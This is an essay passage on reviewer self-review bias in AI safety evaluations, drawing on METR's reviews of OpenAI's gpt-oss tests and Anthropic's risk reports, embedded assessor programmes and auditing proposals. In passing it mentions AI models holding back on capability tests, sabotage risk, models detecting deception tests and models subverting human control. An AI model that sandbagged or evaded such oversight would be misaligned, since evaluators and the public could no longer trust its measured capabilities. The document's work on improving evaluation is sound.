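In a classroom experiment, auditing students looked for confirmation of a hypothesis that an instructor had given them, but not of one they had come up with themselves. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people become attached to what they made, though the students had invested very little in their hypotheses and may have deferred to the instructor. The result still suggests that a reviewer told to test somebody else's plan needs the exercise too.

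### Listing the doubts that would defeat a claim

Some safety engineers build the opposing argument into the safety case. In eliminative argumentation, a method developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, the author lists the doubts, called defeaters, that could defeat each claim. Confidence in the claim grows as evidence removes them. Hawkins's practice of challenging each level of an argument, described earlier, has the same aim.

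For the claim that the 40 tasks represent real attacks, the list might look like this:

- Real attackers use tools that the tasks do not provide.
- The testers gave the model too few attempts at each task.
- Attacks on infrastructure take many more steps than any of the tasks.
- The model could have solved more tasks but held back.

Each doubt stays open until someone supplies evidence against it. If the reviewer had written the entry about tools before the tests began, the debugger report would have answered a question already in the file. A reviewer can accept such an answer with less embarrassment, and anyone reading the file could see that the plan had passed with the question still open.

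A committed reviewer can defeat the method by listing doubts that are easy to answer. The number of doubts removed is also a poor measure of confidence, because a plan that has dealt with three of these four is still inadequate if the remaining doubt is the one about tools. The list can also leave out doubts that nobody thought of. The reviewer who forgot debuggers when choosing the tasks could forget them again when listing doubts, although a general prompt such as "what do real attackers have that this test lacks?" gives them a better chance of remembering than checking the tasks one by one.

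A fairly simple experiment could test whether listing defeaters helps reviewers find gaps. Researchers could give reviewers a plan with a known gap, ask half of them to list defeaters and the other half to write an ordinary review, and count how many in each group find the gap. They would also need to include plans without serious gaps, since listing defeaters might make reviewers more likely to reject any plan.

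### Journals that approve a method before the results

Registered reports in scientific publishing are much like assurance plans. Reviewers judge a study's question and method before the researchers collect any data. They often ask for changes, so many of them help write the plan in a small way. If they are satisfied, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results. The researchers then carry out the study and submit the full paper, which the same reviewers usually review.

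The psychology and neuroscience journal *Cortex* introduced registered reports in 2013, and hundreds of journals have since adopted them. The format is meant to stop reviewers and editors from favouring exciting results, and it seems to work. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens reported in 2021 that 44% of registered reports in psychology supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Researchers may choose the format for riskier ideas, which would explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

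Journals rarely reject a registered report at the second stage, but the rules would produce a low rejection rate even if every reviewer were impartial. The low rate alone therefore doesn't show that reviewers are lenient towards methods they helped shape. At that stage, reviewers check whether the researchers followed the approved method, whether the data passed agreed quality checks and whether the conclusions follow. They generally may not reject the paper because they have changed their minds about the method. The first stage has also already removed many weak studies, and researchers whose study collapses may never submit the final paper.

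A low rejection rate would be evidence of bias only if many of the papers deserved rejection under those rules. Nobody can tell from the rate alone whether they did, and the same problem applies to the FDA's withdrawals of its trial agreements.

Journals could learn more by sending each finished paper to one returning reviewer and one new one. Both would judge it under the normal rules and also say whether, knowing what they know now, they would approve the method. This second answer would not affect publication. If the returning reviewers said yes much more often about the same papers, commitment would be a likely reason, although they might also understand the method better. Asking both reviewers to explain the method's main weakness would help distinguish between these explanations.

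Copying the format's rule against reopening the method would be a mistake in safety review. The format protects researchers from reviewers who turn against a method because they dislike the results, but a false pass in safety review comes from a reviewer who is too willing to stand by the method. A flawed safety plan may also lead to the release of a dangerous system, whereas a flawed published study does limited damage because other researchers can criticise it and run a better one.

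The quality checks are more worth copying. A registered report often includes a test that should come out a certain way whether or not the hypothesis is true, to show that the method can detect an effect. For the hacking plan, a professional could attempt the 40 tasks with their usual tools, and then again in the restricted setting the model will face, before anyone tests the new model. If the professional does far worse in the restricted setting, the setting is hiding ability and the test is invalid. This check would have had a good chance of exposing the missing debugger before the reviewer had a result to defend.

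### Objecting without drafting

In Britain, independent safety assessors may object to a safety argument but may not write any of it. Like the ban on auditors designing their clients' financial systems, this rule is meant to prevent reviewers from becoming committed to what they review.

The profession has never been entirely clear about what the role is. Froome traces some of the confusion to 1991, when Britain's defence ministry first required the role on its projects. The drafters called it "assessor", but a committee changed it to "auditor" late in the process. An auditor ordinarily checks whether people followed their plans. Froome argues that this is insufficient because safety is a property of the equipment, so somebody has to judge the equipment itself. A reviewer who is too nervous about giving advice could check only the paperwork and stop asking whether the plan is adequate.

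Objecting and drafting are hardest to keep separate when a reviewer is involved in drafts. The ISA Working Group's *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016) allows assessors to comment on drafts and encourages them to warn developers early about serious concerns. But it says the assessment applies to the final version, and earlier comments inform the assessment without being part of it. Under the guidance, the developer may comment on the assessor's report before it is final but may not veto it or require changes.

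The guidance requires the assessor to look at the whole plan again, which is a sensible protection against a common shortcut. An assessor who made 20 comments on a draft will be tempted to check only that the developer dealt with all 20 and then approve the result. In the hacking example, none of the comments mentioned the missing debugger, so dealing with every comment would leave the gap untouched. Assessors may not review the whole plan again when a deadline is close, even though the guidance requires it.

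Regulators who issue a "letter of no objection" face a similar temptation. Such a letter states that the regulator has examined the case and that the developer has resolved every issue to the regulator's satisfaction, while the developer remains responsible for safety. The ISA Working Group's *Is independence an overrated virtue?*, in written answers after a 2020 webinar, calls this approach reasonable in many ways but warns that it can lead to weak regulation when a lot depends on getting a system into service.

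Requiring assessors to be independent prevents them from defending their own work, but it also excludes people with useful knowledge. One webinar attendee, who had worked on a system for 20 years, worried that the only really competent people were in its supply chain. The attendee asked how a project could use their expertise if assessors had to be free of conflicts of interest. The reply was that contracts can provide for such support while protecting independence, but that there are "no 'free lunches'".

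Froome describes another form of the same difficulty. A company can reasonably refuse an assessor who works for a competitor, because the assessor can't forget the company's secrets afterwards. But competitors employ many of the people who understand the technology, so the project may have to accept an assessor who knows less about it.

The more a reviewer's advice would have improved the plan, the more is lost by forbidding it. The figures below are invented to show the trade-off for 100 plans.

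| Arrangement | Inadequate plans | Share of these the reviewer passes | False passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer helps draft the plan | 15 | 40% | 6 |
| The reviewer only objects | 30 | 20% | 6 |
| A separate adviser helps draft, and the reviewer only objects | 15 | 20% | 3 |

In this example, the reviewer's help halves the number of inadequate plans but doubles the chance that the reviewer passes an inadequate one, so the same number get through. Having the reviewer help draft plans would be worthwhile if the help improved them any more or biased the reviewer any less. People who think independence is overrated and people who defend it could both be right about different industries. Measuring these two effects would settle the disagreement, but neither side has done so.

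The ISA Working Group prefers the arrangement in the last row, in which projects hire separate consultants for advice. That arrangement produces the fewest false passes here, but it needs another expert, and a field short of reviewers will probably be short of advisers too.

Reviewers who are banned from giving advice can still convey much of it by explaining their objections well. A reviewer who writes "These tasks leave out tools that real attackers use" gives the developer most of the information they need, and leaves them to choose the new tasks. This works less well if the developer doesn't know how to build those tasks. It can also take several rounds of rejection to reach a plan that the reviewer could have written quickly.

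Reviewers can also use their expertise without sharing it with the developer. Froome notes that assessors may run their own analyses, such as separate estimates of software reliability. The hacking reviewer could build ten tasks with common attack tools, keep them out of the plan, and run them as a check after the developer finished its own tests. The reviewer might become attached to the private tasks, but this would give them no reason to defend the developer's 40.

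If a reviewer does give advice, the Working Group's guidance is to document it so that others understand its context. For an assurance plan, the record could mark each task, threshold and argument that came from the reviewer. Anyone relying on the verdict would then know where the reviewer was judging their own work.

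## Reviewers who shape AI developers' tests and risk reports

In 2025 OpenAI prepared to release gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone could download and retrain. A terrorist or criminal could remove its safeguards and train it further on dangerous material. Before the release, OpenAI tried this itself to find out how dangerous the model could become, and asked outside experts to criticise its method. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, later published an account of its advice and how OpenAI used it. The account is one of the better public records of a reviewer helping to shape an AI developer's tests.

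### METR's advice on the gpt-oss tests

OpenAI gave the model extra training in biology and hacking, then tested whether it reached the "High" capability thresholds in the company's safety framework. METR received an early draft of the paper describing this method, details of the training data, and transcripts from tests of an older model that had been through the same process. METR then met OpenAI's researchers to ask questions.

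METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI had limited reviewers to recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, improved the tests or added new ones, and could be carried out within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain. OpenAI did not ask METR whether releasing the model was a good idea.

Limits like these can leave a reviewer attached to a plan whose worst flaw they could not raise. If a test would take two months to make realistic, the reviewer can only suggest smaller improvements, and may later feel responsible for the improved version. METR at least published the limits, so readers can see what its advice did not cover.

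| Type of recommendation | Made by METR | Implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the model to show its full ability | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

METR understood that OpenAI had reported adopting nine of the 17. The extra one may be a request for clear criteria for rating a model "High", which METR considered only partly addressed but OpenAI listed as implemented.

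The totals are hard to reconcile in another way. OpenAI's gpt-oss model card lists three outside reviewers: METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. It counts 22 recommendations, 12 of them highly urgent, and reports that OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the urgent ones. If METR made 17 of the 22, the other two reviewers made five between them. But METR marked only six as urgent, so the other two would need to have made six urgent recommendations. OpenAI presumably counted differently, perhaps by merging similar requests. Readers cannot tell from these totals which reviewer was behind each change.

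Some of the advice led to evidence in favour of the release. ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can correct mistakes in laboratory procedures, was especially important because an earlier OpenAI model had beaten the expert standard on the other three biology tests. METR urgently requested more checks on it, and OpenAI's response included a new test, TroubleshootingBench, with three questions on each of 52 procedures that are not available online. OpenAI set the indicative threshold at 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts, and every model it tested scored lower. Its internal safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached the "High" level in biology or hacking.

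That threshold is open to question. With only 12 experts, the 80th percentile falls close to the third-best score, so recruiting two or three different people could have moved it noticeably. METR asked for checks and did not design this test, but if someone showed that the threshold was too high, METR would still be in a slightly awkward position because its advice would have helped produce the misleading reassurance.

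### Advice the developer takes and advice it refuses

METR's strongest criticism concerned the criteria for rating a model "High". OpenAI replied that it used a holistic process covering test results, possible threats and safeguards. METR raised the issue again after the paper came out, and OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. METR's criticism was reasonable, because criteria set in advance restrain a developer much less when nobody outside can check them.

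METR complained that OpenAI had declined to do what it asked, even though METR's nondisclosure agreement required OpenAI to approve the account before publication. This is some evidence that METR did not simply defer to the company. But it isn't evidence that METR would criticise its own work, because a reviewer who complains that a developer ignored their advice is defending that advice.

| | Reviewer later criticises the result | Reviewer later accepts the result |
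|---|---|---|
| **Developer adopted the advice** | The reviewer can find fault with their own contribution | The advice was good, or the reviewer is committed to it |
| **Developer refused the advice** | The refusal was a mistake, or the reviewer is committed to the advice | The reviewer can give up their own proposal |

The most useful cases are in the top left and bottom right, where reviewers act against their earlier position. METR's complaint belongs in the bottom left. It may resemble the low ratings that supervisors in Schoorman's study gave to employees they had not wanted to hire.

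METR's treatment of adopted advice is harder to interpret. One urgent request was for graphs showing how the model's scores in biology and hacking improved with more attempts. METR counted this as implemented, although it also reported that OpenAI had provided such graphs for only one test. METR may have been generous because OpenAI had broadly followed its advice, or it may have thought one test was enough. We can't tell which from a single example.

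METR originally referred to differences between the draft and the published paper when describing OpenAI's response to the request for criteria. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because the company treats drafts as confidential. METR did so and reported that its conclusions had not changed. However, outsiders studying reviewers' commitment need to compare drafts with final versions, because the differences are the clearest evidence of what reviewers contributed.

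### A survey of 16 employees

METR's later work with Anthropic is better documented. In early 2026 METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of Anthropic's report on whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model might sabotage the company's work, and published both reviews. It also reviewed part of another Anthropic report and published that review. This second report covered the danger that AI could automate scientific research and so speed up the development of hazardous technology, including more powerful AI.

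Anthropic argued that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe in this way was very low. Most of the company's tests of independent work could no longer measure the model's limits because it had done so well on them, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and supporting software.

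METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* identified several weaknesses in this evidence. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% gave the same answer as one who put it at 1%. Employees could see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to decide whether to rule out a higher danger level. One table had a label describing capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

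Five employees initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but pointed out that people might feel pressure to give reassuring answers in a conversation.

Contacting only those five could distort the result even without any pressure. Suppose four of the 16 employees truly think the model could replace a researcher and the other 12 don't, but a quarter of each group misread the question and give the opposite answer. Three of the four then say yes, as do three of the 12, which makes six worrying answers. If Anthropic contacts only those six, it corrects the three mistaken answers but never finds the employee who mistakenly said no, so it reports three instead of four. People in earlier experiments similarly scrutinised unwelcome evidence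 more closely than welcome evidence.

METR also argued that the survey covered too narrow a danger. AI could greatly speed up research without fully replacing researchers, for example by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while humans decide what to study. The survey would miss this even if its results were perfectly accurate, much as the hacking test missed what a model could do with a debugger.

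METR judged the report's conclusion to be right but its evidence inadequate. By the time of the review, people outside Anthropic had used the model for months without credible reports of it automating any dangerous field of research, and METR's own tests also supported the conclusion. A more lenient reviewer could have approved the original argument because of this new evidence. METR instead assessed the argument separately from the conclusion. Reviewers have to do this to avoid approving a weak argument just because its conclusion is true.

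But METR was partly relying on its own measurements. It disclosed this, and the public record gave it a second source of evidence, but if its tests underestimated the model, METR was judging flawed evidence that it had produced itself.

### Publishing a review before and after the changes

METR sent Anthropic both its original review and an updated version on 27 April 2026. The original assessed the report as it stood. METR removed two issues from the updated version, which assessed the report as METR expected it to look once Anthropic had responded to the original.

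| Problem in the original report | METR's rating | Change METR expected |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic counted an employee who never directly answered the crucial question as having said no | Significant | Explain that this employee had not directly answered |
| Anthropic left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements the survey asked about | Minor | Add the word |

In its original review, METR had a significant issue with how Anthropic presented the survey. It had no issues with the presentation in the updated review, but it kept its objections to the survey itself, such as the missing option for very low probabilities.

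Because METR published both reviews, readers can see that its favourable rating for presentation was for a correction it had prompted. With only the updated review, the rating would have looked like praise for Anthropic's original work. Readers can also see that the correction was limited, since a more accurate description would not make the survey better evidence. METR recommended that readers use the original review, which is a sensible default for anyone who wants a judgment unaffected by the reviewer's own suggestions.

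Paired reviews cannot reveal objections that the reviewer dropped or softened before finishing either published version. METR began work on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and sent a draft review on 14 April. Anthropic's replies could have persuaded METR to make such changes. The changes would often be right, since developers know things that reviewers don't. Publishing the March list as well would let readers see which objections disappeared and why.

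METR also wrote the updated review before seeing the final changes, so it had in effect agreed in advance to accept them. It reduced this problem by promising another review if the new report differed in ways that affected METR's opinions.

Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's review but didn't use it, and made no redactions. A developer with a veto could allow favourable reviews and block damaging ones, leaving the public with a misleading sample. Anthropic partly guarded against this by letting METR say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the report. If the review had never appeared, people would have had reason to ask what happened to it.

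Researchers could use paired reviews to measure leniency by adding a reviewer who had made no suggestions. Suppose the original reviewer and the newcomer both score a report's first version at 4 out of 10. After the developer makes the original reviewer's changes, the original reviewer gives it 7 and the newcomer gives it 5. The original reviewer's score rose by two points more, so they may be overvaluing the changes by that amount. They might also understand the changes better, so the researchers should ask both people to explain their scores. Comparing improvements at least prevents a generally strict or generous reviewer from distorting the result.

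METR's recommendations to Anthropic could provide a real test. METR suggested a larger survey, more neutral wording and an answer option for chances below 1%. It also suggested tracking other signs of progress, such as how efficiently Anthropic's methods use computing power. If Anthropic adopts these ideas and METR later reviews the resulting evidence, METR will be judging a survey it helped design. If METR found the new survey still inadequate, that finding would belong in the top left of the earlier table.

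### The August 2026 risk report

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports more than once. For an early review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts of the report with METR. A year later, METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report under quite different conditions.

The first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could again veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. METR made small changes after receiving Anthropic's comments but kept its conclusions.

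METR had extensive private data for the second. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it disagreed with Anthropic on an important point, because it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

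The disagreement was partly about how to describe a borderline figure. In its public report, Anthropic described AI's effect on the pace of its research as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from one of Anthropic's leading indicators that research was going 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's wording was defensible because the company thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but it gave readers little idea of how close the estimate was to two.

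METR was evidently still willing to criticise Anthropic after working with it for a year, which is evidence against the idea that familiarity always makes reviewers lenient. It is weaker evidence about whether reviewers become committed to plans they helped write, because the dispute concerned how Anthropic had read and presented its own figures, and METR did not have to find fault with a test it had recommended.

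Outsiders also had limited ways to check METR's judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the review, measured how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

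Ambiguous evidence lets a committed reviewer favour their earlier view, and redaction stops outsiders from noticing. There is no sign that this happened here, since METR's conclusion was less favourable than Anthropic's. But the same arrangement would offer little protection if METR were defending its own earlier advice. A second reviewer allowed to see the private evidence could check METR's judgment without making Anthropic's secrets public.

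### Assessors who work inside the company

AI developers have begun to give some reviewers much closer access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that outsiders need to understand its systems almost as well as it does, and that some of the relevant information is too sensitive to publish. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

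A month later OpenAI announced a similar but more limited programme. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Critics focused on how much access the assessors would have. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the terms appeared much more restrictive than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme but concluded that it fell short of that promise.

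More access would help assessors find flaws, but it would not stop them from becoming committed to their own suggestions. It could even make this more likely, because an assessor who sits near the developer's staff and sees tests while they are being built will have many chances to suggest improvements informally. Those suggestions may go unrecorded.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. For six weeks, staff from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating by its models. They will give their views to OpenAI and the public. The two organisations intend to follow this with a fuller assessment of the same kind of tests in early 2027.

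That schedule could easily lead to self-review. Suppose Transluce finds during the pilot that models can tell when they are being tested for deception. It recommends less obvious scenarios, and OpenAI adopts them over the winter. If the same Transluce staff return in 2027, they will have to judge whether the scenarios they recommended are realistic enough. The terms in the announcement do not rule this out, though Transluce has a separate independence policy.

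The terms address several other threats to independence. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. OpenAI can reject proposed assessors over conflicts of interest. Transluce can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive an unredacted report. That committee would be well placed to receive a list of the changes Transluce had recommended, so that someone could assign a different reviewer to judge them.

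Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly pursue their own goals, has worked with OpenAI for even longer. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the two have together stress-tested OpenAI's training methods for preventing such behaviour. Six Apollo staff will now spend four months inside OpenAI examining, among other things, whether its training encourages models to subvert human control and whether its tests can detect such behaviour. If all six work full time, that is 24 person-months, six times the effort spent on the DeepMind review.

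This experience makes Apollo unusually well qualified, but it also means that the team may encounter methods Apollo helped to develop or test. It would be sensible for people who worked on the earlier projects to explain those methods, and for colleagues who did not to decide whether they are adequate. Those colleagues would still share an employer and probably many assumptions, so an assessor from one of the other three organisations would be better for the most important judgments.

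The companies' general independence rules are only partly relevant. Anthropic's criteria include having no equity in the company under evaluation and not depending on it financially or operationally, which protects against the influence of money. OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Such rules could limit commitment only if they covered assessors' past advice as well as their past jobs.

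### How proposed auditing standards treat self-review

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors have deep access to AI developers' private information and assess the whole company as well as individual models. To keep auditors independent, it recommends disclosure of financial relationships, standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and cooling-off periods for people moving between auditing and industry. It also calls for new ways of paying auditors.

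These safeguards mainly address money and careers, so they would do little about a reviewer's commitment to their own suggestions.

Another recommendation from Brundage and colleagues could increase reviewers' commitment. They want auditors to be able to define the measures and criteria for a test, because otherwise auditors may only confirm results from tests the developer chose. This is a good reason, since a developer has an obvious interest in easy tests and an auditor choosing tests before the results arrive usually does not. But an auditor who sets the pass mark and later judges whether it was adequate is in the same position as the hacking reviewer.

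Involving the auditor is probably still better than leaving the choice to the developer, but it is unclear who should judge the auditor's choice. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia when no single organisation has all the necessary expertise. The same arrangement could limit self-review if one member defined the tests and another judged them.

They also propose that an audit's conclusions should lapse automatically when the main assumptions behind them stop being true. This goes further than the clause suggested earlier for reopening the hacking plan, because the verdict would lapse without the reviewer having to change it.

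The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, puts more emphasis on early advice. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes a "methodology review", in which outsiders examine whether a developer's tests measure what they should. The Forum says such reviews are most valuable early because the developer can still improve the tests. It also recommends that reviewers and developers confer repeatedly when reviewers examine a complete safety argument. METR cites the Forum's description as fitting its own work on gpt-oss.

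The Forum is right that late criticism is often less useful, but its approach makes reviewers co-writers almost by design. One remedy is the "robustness assessment", which its report describes for a different purpose. In this assessment, outsiders test a safety claim using methods they choose themselves. A developer could use one organisation for the early methodology review and another for the robustness assessment. The second would be likely to notice if the first had helped build a test that looked good but measured the wrong thing.

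In notes on the online forum LessWrong, Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research instead distinguishes generating facts, such as by testing whether a model can perform a dangerous task, from analysing the evidence to judge how much risk there is. METR did the first in its tests of dangerous capabilities and the second in its review of Anthropic's sabotage report. Shlegeris doubts that the same organisation needs to do both, and criticises Brundage and colleagues for conflating them.

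Shlegeris's main reason for separating the two jobs is that they need different skills. Separating them would also prevent some self-review, such as METR relying on its own tests when judging Anthropic's conclusion, but not all of it. In the gpt-oss case, METR recommended changes but ran no tests, so OpenAI, not METR, generated the facts in the ordinary sense. If METR then analysed the results, it could be judging its own ideas even though it did only one of the two jobs.

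A rule based on contributions would be more precise. An organisation could propose, run and judge different tests, but nobody would judge a test they had proposed. The record of reviewers' advice suggested earlier could also show who ran each important test and who judged whether it was adequate.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims made by developers. Each claim would have an identifiable author, which could make such a record easier to keep. This structure works well if the developer writes the claim, the evaluator chooses how to challenge it, and someone else judges whether the challenge was hard enough, but less well if the evaluator first helps the developer reword the claim until it passes.

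### Using language models as reviewers

Adding reviewers is expensive, so organisations may be tempted to use language models instead. Brundage and colleagues recommend automating audit procedures wherever feasible. OpenAI has already used models to help test gpt-oss. It used o1-preview to grade gpt-oss's long answers about biological weapons, after checking o1-preview's grades against a biosecurity expert's. It also used o3 to insert mistakes into laboratory procedures, which became training material for the gpt-oss experiments.

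A grader that favours answers resembling its own would make a related model look more capable than it is. In a test for dangerous abilities, that error is cautious because it overstates the danger. But if one copy of a model drafts an assurance plan and another copy reviews it, the same bias would lead the reviewer to pass plans that should fail.

The second copy would not remember writing the plan, so unlike a human reviewer, it would have no earlier decision to justify. But it would have had the same training, so if the first copy overlooked debuggers, the second might well overlook them too.

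If each reviewer misses a serious flaw 50% of the time, and a second copy's errors have a correlation of 0.9 with the first's, the earlier formula for two reviewers gives a 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 47.5% chance that both miss it. The second copy catches only 2.5 additional flaws per 100 flawed plans. A different model that misses flaws just as often, but whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 with the first's, would catch 17.5. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why running the same model again may be a poor substitute for a fresh reviewer.

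Language models would also allow an experiment that is impossible with people. Researchers could have a model draft a plan with a known flaw and then judge the plan in the same conversation. They could give the same plan to a fresh copy of the model with no record of drafting it, and to a different model. The percentages below are invented to illustrate the comparison.

| Who judges the flawed plan | Share of flawed plans passed |
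|---|---|
| The model that drafted it, in the same conversation | 60% |
| A fresh copy of that model | 50% |
| A different model | 35% |

Here the conversation in which the model wrote the plan accounts for 10 percentage points, since the first two judges are otherwise identical. The 15-point gap between the fresh copy and the different model could arise because the fresh copy shares the plan writer's blind spots or taste in plans, or because the different model is a better reviewer. The researchers could check this by having both models draft plans and judge all of them, including some sound plans.

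They would need one more comparison, because the original conversation also contains the reasons for the plan. They would show a fresh copy that conversation as somebody else's work. If the copy became just as lenient, the cause would be the reasons themselves, not the belief that it had written the plan.

Such an experiment could guide the use of AI reviewers, but it would not measure the bias of human reviewers, because a model has no career to protect and has not spent months working with the developer's staff.

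### Measuring the bias directly in AI evaluation

METR's reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic show that a reviewer can help a developer and still publish serious criticism, but most of that criticism concerned the developer's choices. The reviews do not directly test whether co-writing biases human reviewers, because they did not compare METR's judgments of its advice that the developers adopted with the judgments of equally competent people who had given no advice.

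Future releases could provide a better test with little extra work. When several reviewers comment on a developer's tests, the developer could record who suggested each change it adopts. After the results come in, every reviewer would rate the adequacy of each changed test without seeing the others' ratings. If reviewers rated the tests changed at their own suggestion more highly than the other reviewers did, that would be evidence of bias. The gpt-oss review, with three outside reviewers and 11 adopted recommendations, could have supported this comparison, but OpenAI would have had to keep and share a clear record of who proposed each recommendation.

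Reviewers might rate their own changes highly because they specialise in those areas. The researchers should therefore compare these reviewers with specialists in the same areas who suggested no changes. If later evidence shows that a test was flawed, the researchers should return to the ratings to identify which favourable ones were false passes.

One release would have far too few reviewers to show whether they favour their own changes. If they did so by 0.4 standard deviations, the researchers would need about 50 reviewers for an 80% chance of detecting it. With three new reviewers per release, that would take 17 releases. Several developers would probably have to pool their records, and they would need to agree on a common rating scale before the first results arrived.
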